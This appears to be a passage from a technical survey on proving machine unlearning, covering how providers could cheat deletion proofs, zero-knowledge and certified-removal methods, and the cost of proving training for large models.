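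However, a provider that controls the minibatches could retrain without the record and still choose minibatches that move the new model towards the old one. In the earlier forging example, the parameter moved halfway towards the average of each minibatch, so 8 and 2 took it from 0 to 2.5. Suppose the provider now has to delete the 8, leaving 2, 4 and 6. The possible pairs would move the parameter from 0 to 1.5, 2 or 2.5. A random draw would give 2.5 one time in three, but a dishonest provider can pick 4 and 6 every time. All the equations in its proof would still hold, because it did train on those records.

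This saves no computation, since the provider still has to retrain and must also search for suitable minibatches. It would appeal only to a provider that wants to keep the old model's behaviour. *ZK-APEX* (2025) raises the objection against SNARK proofs of retraining, and Wang and colleagues raise it against the hardware protocol too.

A provider that can choose the random seed after a deletion request can use it to rearrange the minibatches. Eisenhofer and colleagues make the seed part of the agreed settings, which prevents this if somebody else chose the seed before training began. The provider might still decide which requests to handle together, which changes the data that the seed acts on. An enclave that draws its own random numbers has a similar weakness if the provider can restart it until the provider likes the result.

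*zkUnlearner* uses a verifiable random function to stop the provider from choosing which records go into a minibatch. This function takes a secret key and an input, and returns a random-looking number with a proof that anyone can check using the matching public key. The provider cannot pass off any other number as the output for the same key and input. The provider uses each number to select a record for the minibatch, and draws again if that record is already in it.

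The theorem behind this method compares how many minibatches the provider can try. With 1,024 records, one of them deleted, and minibatches of 10, a provider with a free choice has

$$\binom{1023}{10} \approx 3.3\times 10^{23}$$

options. With verifiable sampling, it has to use the 103 minibatches that the function selects for each epoch. Let $p$ be the chance that a random minibatch gives nearly the same update as some minibatch containing the deleted record. The chance of at least one match per epoch then falls from

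$$1-(1-p)^{3.3\times 10^{23}} \quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-p)^{103}.$$

Wang and colleagues describe the chance in their theorem as "tremendously diminished", but they give no value for $p$. They leave that to future research, since it depends on the model, the data and how close a match has to be. The chance falls from near certainty to about $10^{-18}$ if $p$ is $10^{-20}$, but only to 64% if $p$ is 0.01. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker than the negligible chance that cryptographers normally require. Using near certainty as the starting point also exaggerates the provider's original freedom, because nobody could try $10^{23}$ minibatches one by one.

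The missing bound matters less than it seems to, because if the provider has no influence over the draw, its new model follows the same distribution as an honest retraining without the record, which is the definition of exact unlearning. Any minibatch that resembles an old one is then a coincidence, as when an honest draw in the example happens to pick 4 and 6. However, *zkUnlearner* doesn't fully establish that the provider has no influence over the draw.

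The provider holds the secret key, and Wang and colleagues let it generate the random numbers at any time before the unlearning. They don't specify when it must register the key or what the inputs must be. If the provider can register several keys or try several inputs, it can keep whichever gives it the most favourable minibatches.

In a safer procedure, the provider would register one key before committing to the dataset. After a deletion request, it would commit to the new mask. The input would be set only after that commitment, using a public random value that nobody could have known earlier. If the public value came first, the provider could adjust its commitment until the sampling suited it. The procedure must also prevent the provider from abandoning an unfavourable run and starting again, since every restart gives it another draw.

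### How realistic is forging?

Later research suggests that forging is harder than the experiment by Thudi and colleagues made it look. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, no different set of records can give exactly the same parameters at a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions quickly on a saved checkpoint. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Those methods had accepted small errors, and Baluta and colleagues found that such errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

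An auditor who replays training on other hardware cannot require an exact match, so the size of the errors matters. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compares the errors from forging with those from honest replay, using a small network on MNIST digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10 photos. The forging results below are the smallest errors achieved with minibatches of 1,000.

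| Case | Distance between the parameters |
|---|---|
| Honest replay, same graphics processor | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| Honest replay, different graphics processor | up to $10^{-6}$ |
| Forgery replacing one record, MNIST, early in training | $10^{-4}$ |
| Forgery replacing one record, MNIST, late in training | $10^{-7}$ |
| Forgery replacing one record, CIFAR-10 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Forgery replacing the whole minibatch, either dataset | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

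Forging came close enough to pass only late in training on MNIST, and even then it often failed. Passing late wouldn't help the provider much, because the deleted record would also have appeared in earlier minibatches, where forging was easy to detect. The auditor still has to choose the tolerance carefully, because a limit of $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest provider that had trained on a different processor.

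These attacks reuse other records from the dataset, but Suliman and colleagues also considered a provider that invents new ones. For fully connected networks, finding a minibatch with exactly the same gradient amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But a usable solution must consist of valid images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and one label each. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find such a solution, and conjecture that doing so may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

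Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much of the space of possible records would work as a substitute. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and records with $d$ features, they prove under mild conditions that the volume of suitable substitutes shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on its gradient. With $d-r=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $10^{-20}$, up to a constant. A forger would therefore need very unusual records, and Dixit and colleagues suggest that statistical tests on the training batches could expose them. A zero-knowledge proof hides those batches, so the provider would have to include the tests in the proof or let an auditor see the data.

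These results don't fully settle what happens when a provider steers the model while retraining it under a proof. Suliman and colleagues forged steps in finished logs, whereas a steering provider can use each new minibatch to correct the errors left by the last. Whether errors grow also depends on the model. Dixit and colleagues prove that errors stay small for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, if the training steps are small enough and the substitute record keeps giving a similar gradient. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Steering is therefore probably most feasible for simple models such as regularised regression, which are also the easiest to cover with a zero-knowledge proof.

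### Similar records that belong to other people

Random sampling does not stop the model from learning from a near-duplicate of the deleted record. Suppose two tourists upload nearly identical photos of a monument and one asks the provider to delete theirs. Retraining still uses the other photo in every epoch, whatever the order, and the model may learn almost the same thing from it. Wang and colleagues call such a record a gradient replica because it changes the parameters in almost the same way as the deleted one.

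They propose that the provider prove, before each update, whether any record in the minibatch has a gradient close to that of the deleted record:

$$\lVert \nabla L(x_m,y_m) - \nabla L(x_u,y_u)\rVert \le \xi.$$

Here $(x_u,y_u)$ is the deleted record, $(x_m,y_m)$ is a record in the minibatch, and $\xi$ is an agreed threshold. For a minibatch of 50, this proof took 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the linear regression update.

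A fixed threshold is likely to raise false alarms late in training, because any record that the model fits well has a gradient near zero. Suppose a model predicts $w\cdot x$, the deleted record has input 2 and answer 14, and another record has input 1 and answer 7. At $w=10$, their gradients are 12 and 3, up to a constant factor. At $w=7$, the model fits both records perfectly, so both gradients are 0 and the check flags the second record as a replica. Comparing the gradients at several points in training would probably work better.

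It is unclear what the provider should do with a flagged record. Deleting it too might violate the rights of the person who contributed it. It would also let a malicious user upload imitations of other people's data and then request deletion to get the originals removed. Each extra deletion also takes computation. Wang and colleagues list these problems but do not solve them.

Training on the other tourist's photo isn't cheating, because an honest retraining would include it too. The provider has cheated only if it planted the duplicate itself. A user may still be unhappy, for instance if a friend's upload shows the same face, but that is a dispute about whose data a request should cover. A simple improvement would be for each request to also cover duplicates the same user uploaded.

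### The same record under a new name

A provider could add a duplicate of a data record by inventing a user or colluding with a real one. The copy has a different identifier, so it counts as new data and the proof of training remains valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues call these copies Sybil data-records and leave them out of scope.

As a partial remedy, they suggest a public log of every record added, similar to the logs browsers use to detect improperly issued website certificates. Anyone could then compare new entries with old ones. If the log contained hashes of the records without the owners' identifiers, exact copies would have matching hashes. The training circuit could make the same comparison privately and reject any record whose contents match a deleted one.

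Neither version catches a copy with one changed pixel, because the changed photo has a completely different hash. Fingerprints that stay similar for similar photos would catch more copies, but publishing them would reveal more about people's data. Eisenhofer and colleagues also point out that a match doesn't prove fraud, since an honest user may have the same or similar data. Two customers can easily have identical shopping records, and a rule that rejected every match would bar the second from contributing after the first had theirs removed.

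Requiring a verified person to sign each upload would make it harder to create fake users, but it would reduce privacy somewhat and wouldn't stop a real person from colluding with the provider. *zkUnlearner* fixes the dataset, which prevents later additions, but the provider could still have planted copies before committing to it.

### Copies the provider keeps

A proof can show that a computation took place, but not that the provider has no other copy of the data it used. The provider can keep the removed record on a backup disk and the old model on another server. Signed predictions would show customers which model answered them, but the provider could still use the old model privately.

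*zkUnlearner* may even require the provider to keep deleted data. Its later proofs refer to the commitment to the original dataset, which includes the masked records, so the provider would normally need those records to produce the proofs. The check for similar gradients needs them too. The hash-chain protocol could work with only the hashes of deleted records. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't stop a provider with direct access to the data from leaking it. They consider this unlikely because the data gives the provider a competitive advantage, though that advantage is also a reason to keep a copy.

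Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) argue in *FHorgEt* that secure unlearning therefore has to keep the data confidential throughout training, prediction and deletion. Their system combines fully homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation. The first lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can train a model on data it cannot read. The second lets several servers compute a result together without revealing their private inputs to each other.

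A common way to combine these techniques is to split the decryption key among the servers, so that decrypting anything requires every share. A server can still copy all the encrypted records, but it can't read them as long as one other server withholds its share. Deletion therefore doesn't require proof that every copy is gone.

*FHorgEt* is secure if at least one server is honest and the others are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This assumption is awkward for a system meant to restrain dishonest providers, since a server that skips the deletion isn't following the protocol. Balbás and colleagues write that standard techniques can extend the protection to servers that actively cheat. *PELTA* (2023) illustrates this approach by adding zero-knowledge proofs to multi-party homomorphic encryption so that the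 parties can check each other's operations. The provider might therefore need both encryption and proofs.

The honest server also has to be independent. If one company ran all the servers, it could combine the key shares and read everything, and users couldn't tell. A regulator or a users' association could run one of them. Even then, the system can't protect data that the provider has already seen unencrypted, which would rule out most existing photo collections.

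Balbás and colleagues report that their proof-of-concept adds no significant overhead to training under homomorphic encryption. This comparison makes the overhead look small, because encrypted training already takes a lot of computation. Azogagh, Birba and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Exact (Un)Learning of Extremely Randomized Trees*, say this is why there is little research on encrypted training. Their method trains encrypted collections of decision trees up to 2.4 times faster than earlier encrypted random forests, but that is also a comparison with other encrypted training.

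Trusted hardware offers a similar arrangement with less computation. Users could encrypt their data so that only an attested enclave can read it, and the enclave could erase the key to a user's record when that user leaves. The protection would depend on the hardware withstanding tampering by its owner. Weng and colleagues' protocol doesn't do this, since it assumes the provider already has the training data.

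### When a cryptographic assumption fails

All these protections assume that nobody can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems, and that assumption can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

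It is therefore unknown whether the weaknesses affect any proof of unlearning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that one outside cryptographer, Filippo Valsorda, took related US government guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. This is an inference, but if it is right, it matters here because *zkUnlearner*'s experiment uses a curve of that size. Anyone who could solve the underlying problem on that curve could recover the secret values behind the trusted setup and forge proofs of deletion. Hardware attestations might not be safer, since they depend on digital signatures, which often use elliptic curves too.

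Moving to the NIST standards would replace encryption and signature schemes, but not the proof system. The provider would have to replace that separately, for instance with one based only on hash functions.

If an assumption behind a proof is broken, the proof is still good evidence provided that users checked it before anyone could exploit the weakness and a reliable record shows its date. But if an assumption behind encryption is broken, a server that kept a copy of the encrypted data can decrypt it years later. Homomorphic encryption usually relies on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. The attack is far from practical against the NIST standards, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

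Software bugs can also let a false proof pass, even if the underlying mathematics is correct. In 2025, the security company zkSecurity described such bugs in Halo2, a widely used proof system, and in a proof program on the Solana blockchain.

### What would close each gap?

| Gap | Does a TEE close it? | Does a zero-knowledge proof close it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable minibatches | Partly, if the enclave draws the random numbers | Only if it also covers the sampling | A key and inputs that the provider cannot choose, and no restarts |
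| Near-duplicates from other people | No | No, but it can flag them | A rule on whose data a request covers |
| Record returns under a new identity | No | Exact copies only, if the circuit compares contents | Verified uploaders and a public log |
| Kept copies of the data or old model | Only if the provider never had them unencrypted | No | Encryption from the start, with an independent server or trusted hardware holding the key |
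| Failed cryptographic assumption | No | No | Replaceable algorithms and dated records of past proofs |

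## Can a cheaper, approximate deletion be proved instead?

Retraining takes the most computation to prove, and it lets a dishonest provider choose which minibatches to use. An approximate edit that involves no training might avoid both problems. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol covers two approximate rules, but the proofs took 1 to 2.5 minutes for a model with only ten weights. *ZK-APEX* (MLSys 2026) proves an approximate deletion from a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network with about 86 million weights. It uses an edit chosen to be easy to prove.

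### The device proves and the company checks

A company distributes a model to people's phones, and each phone personalises its copy on private data such as its owner's photos. Later, someone asks the company to delete some of the original training data. The company can retrain its own model, but every phone still holds a personalised copy of the old one. Each phone therefore has to edit its copy and prove to the company that it did so, so the phone is the prover and the company is the verifier.

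The phone doesn't have the data that its model is supposed to forget, and sending it there would spread records that somebody wanted deleted. The company shouldn't see the personalised model, which can reveal the owner's data. So the company decides which weights to remove, and the phone adjusts the rest.

The person who requested the deletion has no role in this exchange. They still have to trust the company to pick the right weights and to clean up its own model, unless the company proves those steps separately.

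### Zeroing some weights and adjusting the others

The company first estimates how much the loss on the deleted data would rise if a given weight became zero. For weight $\theta_i$ this score is

$$S_i = -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_i\,\theta_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on the deleted data and $c_i$ estimates the curvature, meaning how quickly that gradient changes. The company publishes a mask, a list of the weights with the highest scores, and every phone sets those weights to zero. In the main experiment the mask covered 4% of the weights in the network's fully connected layers.

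The company has to calculate the scores on its own original weights. *ZK-APEX* argues that personalisation changes the weights too little to affect the scores much. That is plausible when a phone trains only a small adapter, but the paper's main experiment fine-tuned the whole network.

Zeroing weights also damages what the phone learned from its owner. The phone repairs this with Optimal Brain Surgeon, a technique from the 1990s for shrinking networks. It estimates a curvature matrix $C$ from the gradients on a sample of its own data. It then looks for the change $\delta$ that sets the masked weights to zero while raising the estimated loss on that data, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top C\,\delta$, as little as possible. The answer is

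$$\delta = -C^{-1}E\,\big(E^\top C^{-1}E\big)^{-1} w_M,$$

where $w_M$ holds the old values of the masked weights and $E$ marks their positions.

Suppose a model has the weights 4 and 3, the mask removes the 4, and

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the weight of 4 to zero and leaving the other weight unchanged raises the estimated loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\cdot 4^2 = 8$. The formula gives $\delta = (-4,\,2)$, so the remaining weight rises from 3 to 5 and the estimated loss rises by only 4. The remaining weight can partly compensate because the two weights tend to matter for the same examples, as the off-diagonal 1 indicates.

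### What the phone proves

The phone does the matrix inversion outside the circuit. It then proves, using the proof system Halo2, that the result satisfies three equations:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \delta, \qquad \delta_M = -w_M, \qquad C\,\delta + E\,\mu = 0.$$

These equations show that the phone changed its model by exactly $\delta$, that the masked weights are now zero, and that $\delta$ is the best repair for the matrix $C$. In the example, $C\delta = (-2,\,0)$, and $\mu = 2$ satisfies the last equation. If the phone had skipped the repair, $C\delta$ would be $(-4,\,-4)$, and no value of $\mu$ could cancel the lower entry. The mask is public, but the company sees only commitments to the two models and to $C$. The computation uses no minibatches or random numbers that the phone could manipulate.

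However, the equations don't check how the phone calculated $C$. If $C$ had the entries 13, 7, 7 and 4, the same formula would set the remaining weight to 10 instead of 5. For almost any values of the unmasked weights, there is a valid matrix that produces them, so a phone that chose $C$ after seeing the mask could replace the repair with an edit of its own. Under the protocol, the phone commits to $C$ before the deletion request arrives, and the company would need to enforce that order strictly.

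*ZK-APEX* also assumes that the commitment to the old model is genuine, for instance because the phone has proved how it personalised the model. Otherwise the phone could edit a decoy model. The proof also doesn't show that the phone erased its old model. The stated guarantee is that all later predictions and updates must refer to the new commitment, but nobody checks which model the phone uses when it answers its owner's queries offline.

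### Where the ten-million-fold saving comes from

The main experiment used a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet as the company's model and images from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, as the personal data. The deletion covered 33,600 randomly chosen training images, 2.6% of the total. The membership score measures how well an attack can tell deleted images from unseen ones, and a score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing.

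| Method | Accuracy on deleted data | Accuracy on personal data | Membership score | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 89.5% | 81.0% | 54.0 | none |
| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 50.4 | 1.5 hours |
| Mask and repair | 50.2% | 80.9% | 50.2 | 2.0 hours |
| Gradient ascent, one pass | 50.2% | 72.6% | 50.3 | 4.9 million hours (estimate) |
| Full retraining | 50.1% | 81.0% | 50.0 | 25 million hours (estimate) |

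Generating the proof of the mask and repair used at most about 0.7 GB of memory. The proof was about 400 MB, and the company needed ten minutes to check it. With a million phones, checking the proofs for each batch of deletions would take one machine 19 years.

The paper's headline figure of about 99% is the share of lost accuracy that the repair recovered, here 6.6 of the 6.7 points lost to the mask. For OPT-125M, a small language model personalised on Rust code, the repair recovered 4.0 of 5.8 points, or about 70%. The model's accuracy on the deleted code fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, close to a retrained model's 61.5%.

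The two-hour run used a server with 32 virtual processors. On an iPhone 14 Pro Max, proving one block of the network took up to a few hours. This network has twelve blocks, so a phone might need a day or more.

The claimed saving of more than ten million times comes from dividing 25 million hours, the estimated time to prove retraining, by two hours. Nobody ran the retraining proof, which would take about 2,850 years. The circuits for computing gradients didn't fit into 256 GB of memory, so the researchers estimated the time roughly by splitting the circuits into smaller pieces, timing the pieces, and multiplying by the number of pieces per image and the number of images. If gradient ascent went through the 33,600 deleted images once, the estimate for gradient ascent implies 146 hours per image. At that rate, a single pass over the remaining 1.26 million images would take about 180 million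 hours, so the estimate for retraining looks too low, if anything.

The comparison still makes the approximate method look better than it should, because a proof of retraining covers everything that went into the new model, while the two-hour proof assumes that the old model has already been verified by some other means. If the phone had to prove its personalisation with the same gradient circuits, even a single pass over a thousand images would take about 146,000 hours.

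### Applying an edit is not the same as forgetting

A valid proof shows that the phone applied the company's mask and a repair. It would be just as valid if the mask had removed a random 4% of the weights, so it doesn't prove forgetting. *ZK-APEX* acknowledges this and measures forgetting in experiments.

The edited model nearly matches the retrained one in every column, but the match is less reassuring because it is unclear why retraining lowered accuracy on the deleted images so much. The deleted images were a random sample, so they were ordinary unseen images for the retrained model, which recognised only about half of them. If the original model had also recognised only about half of unseen images, against 89.5% of those it trained on, an attack that guessed "member" whenever the model was right would score about 70, not 54. The size of the mask also matters. With a 4% mask, the edited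 model forgot about as much as the retrained one when up to 10% of the data was deleted, but noticeably less at 20%.

A model can also pass accuracy and membership tests, like other output-based checks, while keeping the knowledge. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven approximate methods on image classifiers that had to forget whole categories. After one method retrained a CIFAR-10 model on wrong labels, the model never identified the forgotten category. But a new linear classifier trained on the model's internal features identified it 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% before the deletion.

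But a model retrained without the category scored 77.4% on the same test, because features learned from other categories are useful for this one too. On CIFAR-100, with one category forgotten, the retrained model scored higher than all seven edited ones. The fair measure is how much higher an edited model scores than a retrained one, and this varies a lot.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) found a clearer difference between edited and retrained networks on handwritten digits. A linear map from the edited network's features back to the original's restored accuracy on the forgotten data to between 84% and 97% for six approximate methods, compared with 59% for retrained networks. But when the last layer was refitted instead, retrained networks scored about as high as edited ones.

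Some methods do better. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that with two unlearning methods for language models, no prompt, password or trigger brought the knowledge back, although light further training could restore some of it. This matters for phones, which may keep personalising their models after the deletion. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that edited language models tend to recover forgotten content even when the further training uses harmless data.

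### A bound on what remains

Certified removal replaces such tests with a mathematical limit on the influence that a deleted record can still have. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from the two distributions in the definition of exact unlearning, but let them differ slightly. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $M$ the removal method, $D$ the data and $x$ the record. For every set $T$ of possible models, they require

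$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[M(A(D),D,x)\in T]}{\Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in T]} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely than it would have been without the record. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives exact unlearning. A looser version also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the limit fails.

Their method applies one correction to a trained linear model with weights $w^*$:

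$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the deleted record's gradient and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss on the remaining data. Suppose a model has one parameter, trained to minimise the sum of squared distances to the records 4, 8 and 3, so the parameter is their average, 5. The gradient for the 8 is $2(5-8) = -6$, and the curvature for the other two records is $2+2=4$. Removing the 8 therefore changes the parameter to $5 - 6/4 = 3.5$, which is exactly the average of the remaining records, 4 and 3.

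The correction is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression it leaves a small error, which can be enough to reveal that the deleted record was used. For example, if one weight is non-zero only when a certain person's record was in the training data, shrinking that weight almost to zero still shows that the record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the error. The errors add up over successive deletions, so the provider eventually has to retrain.

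A provider can also satisfy the definition without changing the model if it was trained with differential privacy. This property of a training algorithm ensures that no single record changes the distribution of models by more than a set factor, so the model already meets the definition for any one record. Guo and colleagues note that training this way usually reduces accuracy a lot.

### Proving the bound

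A certified method still needs evidence that the provider ran it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove the bound itself in zero knowledge for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

1. Before any deletion request, the provider commits to all its training records.
2. After a request, it finds new weights using the remaining records, by whatever method it likes, and commits to them.
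3. It proves that the gradient of the average loss over the remaining records is no longer than a threshold $\Delta$.
4. The provider and the verifier jointly generate random noise, which stays hidden in a commitment, and the provider adds it to the weights.

A short gradient means that the weights are near the bottom of the bowl, at most $\Delta/\lambda$ away, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. Honest retraining would end up equally close to the same point. The two results are therefore at most $2\Delta/\lambda$ apart, and noise with standard deviation

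$$\sigma = \frac{2\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\lambda\,\epsilon}$$

hides the difference. With $\Delta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the models differ by at most 0.02 and the noise is about 0.07 per weight.

This proof checks the final weights rather than the training steps that produced them, so a provider that manipulates its choice of minibatches can shift the weights by no more than the noise hides. The provider also has to prove only one gradient per remaining record, however many passes the training took. Bell and colleagues timed a closely related proof, of differentially private training, which took about three hours on a laptop for logistic regression on 60,000 images. A deletion proof of that size should take about as long, since it checks about as many gradients, but they didn't measure one.

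The provider still chooses which data to commit to, so it might also have to prove that an individual signed each record. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) suggests this for an earlier proof of private training.

### Which models have such bounds?

Useful bounds exist mainly for linear and logistic regression and similar models. They also work for the last layer of a neural network if the rest of the network stays fixed and was never trained on the deleted data. Research on the convex case continues, and *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) still uses regression with linear models as its worked example.

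Even there, rounding can break a bound that holds in exact arithmetic. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, certified a final layer with 3,073 features on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B language model. In a separate stress test, a service updated its stored equations after each deletion, rounding each time. Checking models against those stored equations let through nearly all the ones that were too far from a retrained model, while the paper's own check let through none. A proof circuit also rounds, so a provider would have to include the rounding error in the bound it proves. Zhao and colleagues add that closeness to a retrained model doesn't establish that the meaning of the data is gone, since the model may learn the same thing from the remaining records.

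A deep network's loss has many low points, so a small gradient doesn't show that a model is near the one retraining would have produced. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adding a constant to the curvature matrix so that the one-step correction at least remains well defined. Other methods require a known limit on how fast the network's gradient can change, which *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out effectively rules out modern networks. Its own method doesn't have this requirement and instead trains the model further, with noise added at each step. This makes a guarantee possible for deep networks, but to prove that it holds, a provider would have to prove every noisy training step, which brings back much of the computation that approximate deletion was supposed to avoid.

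## How does the cost of proving grow with the model?

Exact deletion from a deep network still requires retraining, and a proof of retraining has to cover every training step. The provider's total work is therefore roughly the work of proving one step times the number of steps.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how the proving work per training step grows with the model, because it tested the same software on three networks of very different sizes. The software proves that a model was trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to every update. Each run covered 20 minibatches, apparently of 32 images each, on a single processor core.

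| Network | Parameters | Proving time | Time per parameter per minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 101,770 | 53 s | 26 µs |
| Small convolutional | 421,642 | 218 s | 26 µs |
| ResNet18 | 11,173,962 | 5,163 s | 23 µs |

Proving time grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, proving one minibatch for a billion-parameter model would take about six and a half hours.

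### Where the work comes from

Part of the work comes from rounding. Proof systems use whole numbers in a finite field, so the provider has to round each weight and store it as a whole number. With two decimal places, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.30 becomes 30. Their product is 3,750, which now has four decimal places, so the provider cuts it back to 37, meaning 0.37. The circuit has to check that

$$3{,}750 = 100\cdot 37 + 50$$

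and that the remainder, 50, lies between 0 and 99. Without the check on the remainder, the provider could replace 37 with 1,000 and use a remainder of −96,250, and the equation would still hold. An ordinary processor rounds as part of the multiplication, but a prover has to do extra work for it.

Proving takes longer when the numbers are more precise. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves updates to a language model's adapters (small sets of extra parameters). Keeping 20 binary digits after the point instead of 12 raised the proving time from 15.6 to 18.9 seconds per step.

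Non-linear functions don't fit naturally into equations made of sums and products. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A common solution is a public table that lists every possible rounded input with its correct output. The prover then shows that each pair it used is in the table. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, do this by combining each input $a$ and output $b$ into one number, $a + r\,b$, where $r$ is random. They then compare two sums:

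$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta+s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta+t_j}.$$

Here $s_i$ are the combined numbers the prover used, $t_j$ are the ones in the table, $m_j$ counts how often the prover used each table entry, and $\beta$ is another random number. Suppose a network applies ReLU to 1, −1 and 1. The correct pairs are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so both sides equal $2/(\beta+1+r) + 1/(\beta-1)$. If the prover claimed that the output for −1 was 1, the left side would contain $1/(\beta-1+r)$, and no table entry could produce that term.

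Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and a single table of them would be too large. Liang and colleagues split each number into digits and use the rule $e^{-(a+b)} = e^{-a}e^{-b}$. A three-digit decimal number would then need three tables of ten entries instead of one table of a thousand. Softmax still took 56–64% of their proving time, because a language model computes a score for every pair of tokens (pieces of text) many times in every layer.

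Matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic in a neural network, but it is comparatively easy to prove using a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5 and claims that they add up to 11. The formula $T(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy$ gives these numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the result, $g(x) = 3 + 5x$. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1) = 3+8 = 11$.
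2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 23$.
3. The prover sends $h(y) = T(4,y) = 9 + 5y$. The verifier checks that $h(0)+h(1) = 9+14 = 23$.
4. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 3, and computes $h(3) = 24$. It then asks the prover to show that the committed numbers really give $T(4,3) = 24$.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different line at the start, such as $3+6x$. That line gives 27 at $x=4$ instead of 23, so the prover would still have to prove a false claim in the next round. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and the verifier picks from about $2^{255}$ numbers, so there is practically no chance that it picks a point where the lines meet. A sum of a million numbers needs only 20 rounds.

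Multiplying a 512-by-2,048 matrix by a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix takes 2.1 billion multiplications. With sumcheck, the prover mainly has to go through the 5.2 million numbers in the two matrices. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the proofs for all the ordinary matrix layers of a billion-parameter model took 4 to 6 seconds. A system with a separate equation for every multiplication would need 134 million equations to multiply two 512-by-512 matrices, which probably explains the 86 GB of memory that discouraged Weng and colleagues from using a SNARK.

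The prover must also commit to the weights and to the intermediate values of the computation before it learns the random numbers. Otherwise, it could invent values to fit those numbers. Committing to the weights of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took Liang and colleagues 138 to 206 seconds, several times longer than the proof itself. They do this only once for a finished model, but training changes the weights at every step.

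These values also take up memory. The parameters of ResNet18 fill about 45 MB when stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, but proving its training raised the program's memory use from 0.4 to 4.3 GB. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call memory the bottleneck for larger experiments. When Akgül and colleagues doubled the size of the adapters, peak memory rose from 23.6 to 37.9 GB.

### How thousands of steps fit into one short proof

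A user could not reasonably download and check a separate proof for each of 10,000 training steps. Recursion solves this by making each proof also confirm that the previous one was valid. Let $z_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, $B_t$ the minibatch and $F$ the agreed update. The proof $\pi_t$ shows that

$$z_t = F(z_{t-1}, B_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(z_{t-1},\pi_{t-1}) = \text{accept}.$$

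After three steps, the user checks only $\pi_3$. It covers the third step and the validity of $\pi_2$, which covers the second step and the validity of $\pi_1$.

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), uses recursion, which means checking one proof inside another. This checking also takes work, much of it for the commitments. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen reduces this work by combining the commitments from different steps, and the size of its proof doesn't depend on the number of steps.

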